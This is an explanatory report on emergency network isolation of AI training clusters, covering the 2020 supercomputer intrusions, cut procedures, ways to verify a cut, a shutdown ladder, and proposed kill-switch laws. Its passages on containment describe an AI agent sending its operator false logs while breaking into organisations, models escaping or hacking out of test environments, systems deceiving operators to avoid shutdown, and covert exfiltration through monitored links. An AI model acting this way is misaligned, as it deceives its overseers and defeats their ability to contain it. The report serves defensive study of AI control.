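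ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, had 118,080 processing cores at the University of Edinburgh. SecurityWeek reports that its operators disabled logins on May 11, 2020, after finding an intrusion on the login servers. Users could no longer reach the machine or submit jobs, but jobs already running or queued continued. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record on May 26 that the incident had put most systems at EPCC, the Edinburgh center that ran ARCHER, out of service.

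Isambard, a smaller regional system, also went offline but kept running jobs for a time. Its administrators, who had found no evidence that the intruders had got in, then removed the remaining jobs and began installing security updates. Switzerland's national supercomputing center, CSCS, closed external access until it could restore a safe environment.

Several German centers went further. *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* reports that Jülich shut down its JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS systems, and the Technical University in Dresden shut down the Taurus supercomputer. The Cyber Post adds that a project in Baden-Württemberg made five clusters unavailable and gave no date for their return.

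The University of Bath is the clearest example of what happened to the rest of an institution when its cluster was attacked. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives a timeline of the response, which Davenport led. Bath's cluster, Balena, had 3,000 cores and about 400 users, while the university's computing service had 25,000 in all.

1. On May 12 at 6:04 p.m., a system administrator recommended blocking outgoing access from Balena. Davenport approved a temporary block three minutes later.
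2. On May 13 at 2:40 p.m., the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised the machine. The team told users 47 minutes later that it was offline.
3. On May 14, the university required people who had used Balena during the attack to change their passwords.
4. On May 22 at 3:19 p.m., Balena returned to service, nine days after it went offline.

The university was due to begin its first online exams on May 18, in the middle of this period, and Davenport's timeline records no interruption to them. Balena was a separate machine that the exam system didn't need, so disconnecting it stopped researchers from using it for nine days but didn't affect teaching.

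The shared identity system caused more trouble than the network. Balena used the same passwords as the university's email, laptops and exam system. Davenport writes that standard practice would have been to make all 25,000 users change their passwords, just before the exams and with no IT staff on campus. He limited the change to people who had been active on Balena between May 3 and 15, and the university kept its help desk open on Friday night and Saturday to help them get back into their accounts. Resetting every password could have disrupted the whole university, even though the network cut affected only one cluster.

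These cases are evidence that an organization can carry on after losing a whole cluster. They are weaker evidence that operators can isolate a cluster completely while it keeps computing. ARCHER's operators blocked user access but let queued jobs run, which probably left storage and management connections open. Running those jobs also carries a risk, because an intruder may have submitted some of them. The operators in Jülich and Dresden avoided that risk by stopping their machines, so no jobs ran.

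A similar but shorter case occurred in April 2026. Heidelberg University announced in *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability* that it had disabled every login server on its Helix supercomputer because of a serious Linux flaw. It also asked users not to start any processes. The university resolved the problem on April 30.

No AI developer or cloud company appears to have published a comparable account of isolating an entire training cluster while other workloads kept running. Companies may have done this without disclosing it, since they have little reason to publicize a security incident. The best evidence from AI clusters therefore comes from routine operations.

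### Routine isolation and emergency cuts

Operators routinely isolate single servers and small groups in large clusters, usually without disconnecting the servers around them. Cloud providers move servers between tenants' networks as customers come and go, and operators of large training systems regularly replace faulty servers. If these changes often disconnected neighboring servers, shared clusters would be unusable.

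Meta's test of fault-tolerant training also provides some evidence at a larger scale. After researchers shut down a group of thousands of GPUs, the rest of the job recovered. The remaining groups had been exchanging gradients with the missing GPUs, so unrelated workloads should be able to recover too. But the researchers had prepared the job for this failure, and shutting down a group is easier than blocking every route out of one that is still running.

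Routine isolation also happens under better conditions than emergency isolation. Software follows the same steps many times a day, usually on a server with no jobs left. The scheduler and network controller are working normally, and nothing on a server with a broken GPU tries to get around the isolation. In an emergency, the cluster may still be full of running jobs, and an intruder or an AI system inside it may try to keep a connection open.

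The risk of error also grows with the number of changes. If closing a link goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts and the errors are independent, closing the 4,032 links counted earlier for a SuperPOD carries about a 33 percent chance of at least one error. A real emergency could be worse, because errors are often related. For example, if the list of ports is out of date, every command based on it may hit the wrong machine.

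Operators could reduce the risk to other workloads by disconnecting one rack first, checking that those workloads are still healthy, and then disconnecting larger groups of racks. This is sensible for containing a fault, but if someone is stealing a model, the pauses may give the transfer time to finish.

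## Who could make the cut, how fast, and how would they check it?

A company that owns the servers, the switches and the building can partition a cluster on its own authority. If the servers are rented or sit in someone else's building, two or three companies each control some of the connections, and perhaps none can cut them all alone. The commands to cut the connections run in seconds or minutes, but noticing a problem and agreeing to act usually take much longer.

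### Who controls which connections

A developer that runs its own data centers, as Meta does, can stop a training job, disable ports on any switch and disconnect a site from the company's backbone. Its network, storage and scheduling teams may hold separate credentials, so the cut could still need several people, but they all work for the same company.

Cloud providers share the controls with their customers. NVIDIA's Infra Controller, for example, lets tenants manage their own InfiniBand partitions but reserves the UFM credentials and the emergency removal command for the operator. A developer renting these servers could move them to a separate partition, but it couldn't shut a switch port or close the management network. The provider could do both, though it may not know what a job is doing or where else the developer keeps copies of the model.

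A colocation operator controls the cross-connects, its own internet routers and the power. It can unplug every cable that leaves a tenant's cage without touching the tenant's switches. This is thorough, but the operator can't separate two clusters inside the same cage.

| Who | What they can cut alone | What is out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer on its own site | Every network on the site, and the job | Circuits and buildings that other companies own |
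| Developer renting from a cloud | Its own firewall rules, partitions, accounts and jobs | Switch ports and the management network |
| Cloud provider | Switch ports, partitions, storage and management links | The developer's accounts and model copies elsewhere |
| Colocation operator | Cables leaving the cage, and power | Individual connections inside the cage |

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical case in which this division of control causes trouble. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation building. The AI agent starts breaking into other organizations. The developer has no control over the agent or its hardware, and the firm sees nothing wrong because the agent is sending it false logs. The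 landlord could pull the cables but has no reason to unless someone warns it.

Contracts could solve part of this problem by naming the people who may ask the landlord to disconnect a cluster. The contracts would also have to specify how the landlord confirms a caller's identity, or an impostor could use the procedure to shut down a competitor's cluster.

### A sequence for a planned cut

The following order suits a cluster whose job should keep running:

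1. **Prepare.** Operators list the links in the cut set, write the switch rules and rehearse them. They keep a copy of the plan that they can read without the frontend, since Facebook's engineers lost many of their own tools in the 2021 outage.
2. **Authorize.** A named person on duty approves a temporary cut.
3. **Pause automatic changes.** Operators suspend job restarts and any controller that would restore the old network settings, or update its records.
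4. **Close the edge.** They shut the uplinks to the organization's network and the internet.
5. **Close shared services.** They block outside storage, schedulers, identity services and name servers. The out-of-band network comes last, because operators may need it to send the other commands.
6. **Check.** They test the boundary from both sides, then test it again after the controllers have had time to reverse the changes.
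7. **Reconnect in stages.** Management access comes back first so that staff can inspect the servers. Storage follows, then the scheduler with new credentials, and the internet last.

Operators who suspect that someone is copying a model should swap the third and fourth steps, closing the edge before suspending the controller. A 2-terabyte checkpoint could cross a SuperPOD's minimum edge connection in 80 seconds. If the controller checks every 60 seconds, operators have up to a minute after closing the edge to suspend the controller before its next check.

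The times for each step are rough estimates from documented cases and simple arithmetic. Those for 4,032 links are based on a SuperPOD boundary that includes only the servers and their backend.

| Step | Estimated time | Main cause of delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a temporary cut | 3 minutes at best | People | Bath's Balena cluster in 2020 |
| Pause controllers and restarts | 5 to 10 minutes | Both | Assumes a few changed settings and one service restart |
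| Close two edge uplinks | Seconds | Software | Port shutdowns on one or two switches |
| Close 4,032 server links | 81 seconds to 67 minutes | Software | One second each, 50 at a time or one by one |
| Watch for reversed changes | At least 15 minutes | Software | NVIDIA's NVLink monitor can take 10 minutes to act |
| Trace the cables | 44 minutes to 67 hours | People | One a minute, for Juniper's 44 links or all 4,032 |
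| Reconnect | Hours to days | People | Balena was offline for nine days |

Operators with tested rules and a short list of links could therefore make the electronic part of the cut in less than half an hour, most of it spent watching for reversals. Operators without a list would first have to find the links.

People can add far more delay. At Bath, the administrator needed more than 20 hours after the temporary block to conclude that intruders had compromised the machine. Waiting for that conclusion before blocking anything would have given the intruders access for most of another day. A temporary cut needs less proof than a shutdown, particularly if it closes only the frontend and training can continue.

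Noticing the problem can take longer still. In July 2026, Anthropic found that some of its cybersecurity tests had run with internet access they should not have had. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest incidents to April, roughly three months before the company began its review on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, had identified all three incidents by the next, and notified the affected organizations on July 27.

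Even a three-minute wait for approval is too long to stop some thefts. In that time, 4.5 terabytes could leave through a SuperPOD's two uplinks at 25 gigabytes a second. A better defense is to keep most of the cut in place all the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. In an emergency, operators of such a cluster only have to remove the exceptions, which should be far fewer than the links in the cut set.

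### Why operators have to test the isolation

An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environments in the Anthropic case. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines connected. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Two of the three organizations confirmed they hadn't detected anything either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

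Anthropic concluded that checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In its August follow-up, the company acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration. It now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model under test look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. A separate review of Anthropic's own recent evaluations found more misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise outside the test environment.

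These environments were far smaller than a training cluster, so the case is only indirect evidence about clusters. It is still strong evidence against accepting a written configuration as proof of isolation, because two companies with security expertise believed a false description of a much simpler system. A cluster has thousands of links and several kinds of network where someone could make the same mistake.

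Testing has limits too. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw that a routine connection test would probably have missed. Operators therefore need to test for open paths and watch for traffic afterward.

### Four ways to check

The most direct check is to try to connect across the cut. From inside the cluster, operators send packets to a neighboring server, the storage system, the management network and a machine on the internet. They then try to reach the cluster from each of those places. Both tests are needed because withdrawing routes can stop incoming packets without stopping outgoing ones.

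The tests have to cover IPv4 and IPv6, TCP and UDP, RDMA and name lookups. For UDP, someone must watch for packets at the far end. Operators should also run every test before the cut, because if a connection was already failing, perhaps because the receiving machine was switched off, its failure after the cut is not evidence that the boundary works. They should also start a long transfer before the cut and confirm that it stops, because some firewalls block new connections but let old ones continue.

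Operators can't rely on software running on a server they suspect to test the partition, because it could falsely report that a connection failed. A trusted laptop on a spare switch port avoids this problem, but it tests only the rules for that port. A better sample would include a few GPU servers restarted from a clean system image, though this would interrupt their job.

Switches also count the packets and bytes that cross each port. The counters for a closed link should stop rising, and operators should read them on the switch outside the boundary, which the cluster's software is less likely to control. Counters are less useful on links that remain open. Suppose operators keep one link open for monitoring data, and it normally carries 5 megabits a second. A program that adds 1 percent to this traffic could send out 540 megabytes a day without an obvious change in the counters. At that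 rate, a stolen password could get out in a fraction of a second, though copying the 204 gigabytes of weights in the Solar Open model would take more than a year.

Next, operators can compare the rules they intended with the ones in force. In Infra Controller, they would check the partitions each port should belong to against UFM's live table. NVIDIA provides no single command for checking the health of an InfiniBand network, but the monitor counts the changes it makes, and that count should stop rising when nothing is wrong. If it rises after an emergency cut, the monitor may be reconnecting isolated servers. The system also raises an alert while a departing tenant's server still has partitions to remove, and it won't give the server to another tenant until the alert clears. Operators could likewise treat a cut as unfinished until every change has registered.

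This comparison detects settings that didn't take effect or that changed later, but not mistakes in the plan itself, such as leaving a storage link in place because nobody knew it led outside.

Someone also has to inspect the cables. A technician can follow every cable that leaves the cluster's racks, compare it with the list, and confirm that the lights on closed ports are off at both ends. Inspection can find devices missing from the drawings, such as the traffic generator in Juniper's lab. It won't reveal a rule that still allows traffic over a cable that belongs there, so operators need the electronic checks as well.

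The people who made the cut shouldn't be the only ones to check it. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation organization, to investigate Anthropic's incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. An emergency test can't take that long, but an outside tester could examine the boundary during a rehearsal and keep the results to compare with those from an emergency.

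### Isolation among the emergency responses

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system on a ladder of six rungs, with the least precise and most costly at the end:

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and credential revocation | Developer or cloud provider | The system has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
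| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Authorities must reach many companies, may miss a path, and have weak or untested legal powers |
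| 6 | Disconnecting the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Fencing off one cluster belongs on rung 2 if its operator does it willingly. Colgan and colleagues identify a weakness at that rung that has more to do with credentials than with network connections. Closing the network stops software in the cluster from using a stolen password, but a copy of the system elsewhere could still use it. Operators should therefore revoke credentials when they close the links.

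Rung 5 is much less precise. A carrier normally sees one customer's connection, which may serve an entire building. Ordering the carrier to shut off that connection could take every workload in the building off the internet and still leave the target cluster connected to its neighbors' servers and to shared storage. Only the cluster's operator, or a provider that controls the switches, can isolate just that cluster. Authorities that want to do so will probably need the operator's help, even if they have the power to compel it.

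They may not get that help quickly. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why the earlier rungs could all fail: the developer won't act, it can't act, its own systems are working against it, or people can't agree soon enough that they have lost control. A capable system might cause all four by deceiving its operators. If companies refuse to act, the paper argues, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts, and a court order takes time. A cut that operators prepared and approved in advance mainly helps when people are slow to agree, and does little about an unwilling company.

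Network isolation also assumes that the system is in a known place. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A model confined to one training cluster could fall in the first group. If it has already spread to other computers, isolating the original cluster removes some of its computing power but doesn't contain it. Axios wrote in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that "There's no single plug to pull." Companies are instead experimenting with several layers of defense. A model that needs far fewer machines to run than to train can run in many places, so the case for isolation is strongest before anything has left the training cluster.

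### Does any law require this ability?

None of the main proposals in the US Congress or the UK Parliament would clearly require operators to be able to isolate one cluster while the rest of a data center keeps running. Several would instead require or authorize shutdowns.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was an early attempt to require a shutdown capability. Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown," including stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. Companies operating large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. To do that, a cloud provider would have had to know exactly which servers the customer was using, which it would also need to know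 to isolate them on the network. But the bill required a shutdown rather than isolation, and it set no test for whether a network boundary worked.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that through June 2026, the strictest state bills on advanced AI failed, while more modest ones close to industry practice became law. SB 1047 fits this pattern.

The closest match in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026. It would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider whether to require graduated measures, such as slowing the model or reducing its computing power, and the risk that these could disrupt critical infrastructure.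 Neither list includes isolating a cluster's network.

After a serious incident, the department could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This might include isolation, because the bill's examples are not exhaustive, but the company might never have prepared for it. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry and report that it had carried out the order. The government would then check through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. Violating the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

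A training cluster might fall outside the bill. By default, the bill covers companies that offer a technology to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. A new model still in training has no customers. A colocation landlord that only houses the servers probably wouldn't count either, although the department could change the definitions.

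Three broader bills were before Congress or in draft by December 4, 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, rely on independent organizations to evaluate models. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline of the third, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a duty to isolate a cluster in any of the three bills. A halting order under the SAFE AI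 Act could stop a model's development, but a company without prepared controls might have to shut down more than necessary to obey it.

A British proposal came closer to requiring a tested ability to shut down. The amendment in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data center or of AI systems in it. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep secure communication channels, hold regular emergency exercises and meet conditions before resuming work. These duties could have applied to data centers used for training. But ministers could have ordered a shutdown only in an emergency involving an AI system already available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so a model still in training could not have justified one on its own.

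ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea in September 2026. Ministers argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The government put forward its own amendment on October 19, but Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says its purpose is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

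Technical guidance doesn't fill the gap. Guo and Tomlinson note that NIST's draft on AI data centers is voluntary for private companies. The incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include verifying containment, but they are voluntary too.

### Should operators have to prove they can do it?

The best argument for a requirement is that operators can't tell from their own plans whether a cut works. The Anthropic case also weakens the objection that competent companies will find such faults without outside pressure. Anthropic found the fault itself, but only after OpenAI disclosed a different incident. The Office of Rep. Lieu calls the two companies' incidents "warning shots" in arguing for a mandatory shutdown capability.

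Partial isolation could also make people more willing to act. A manager who can only shut down a whole building has to weigh a suspicion against the disruption to every customer in it. Closing one cluster's outside links is much less disruptive, and if the suspicion is wrong, the job may not have stopped. Isolation would also preserve the model and its logs for investigators, which the AI Kill Switch Act would require anyway.

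The cost of a drill depends heavily on the cluster. If the cluster has its own switches, local storage and few exits, a drill might not interrupt training. A drill that idles 98,304 GPUs for two hours uses 196,608 GPU-hours, or about $590,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Cloud providers that move servers between customers every week would also have to repeat the drill often or prove that their software redraws the boundary correctly after each move.

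Drills can cause outages, just as planned changes did at Google and Facebook. A button that isolates a cluster is also a target for anyone who wants to disrupt a competitor, so the cluster's owner has to protect the button at least as carefully as the network controller. Starting with a small test cluster would make a drill less dangerous, but it would provide weaker evidence about the full-sized cluster.

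The hardest objection to answer is that a test may give false assurance. An operator could pass a test of every listed link while data left through an unlisted one, or through a neighboring system that shares storage with the cluster. The British government's argument about models abroad is less persuasive here because it applies to models already available in several countries, whereas partitioning a training cluster may be meant to keep the only copy of a model from getting out.

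A narrow requirement seems more defensible than a general one. It could apply first to large clusters that have their own switches, and require a test before training starts and after any change to the cabling or network software. An independent tester would choose some of the paths to test without telling the operator beforehand. Passing wouldn't prove that a determined intruder or AI system couldn't get out, so regulators would have to keep the power to order a full shutdown.
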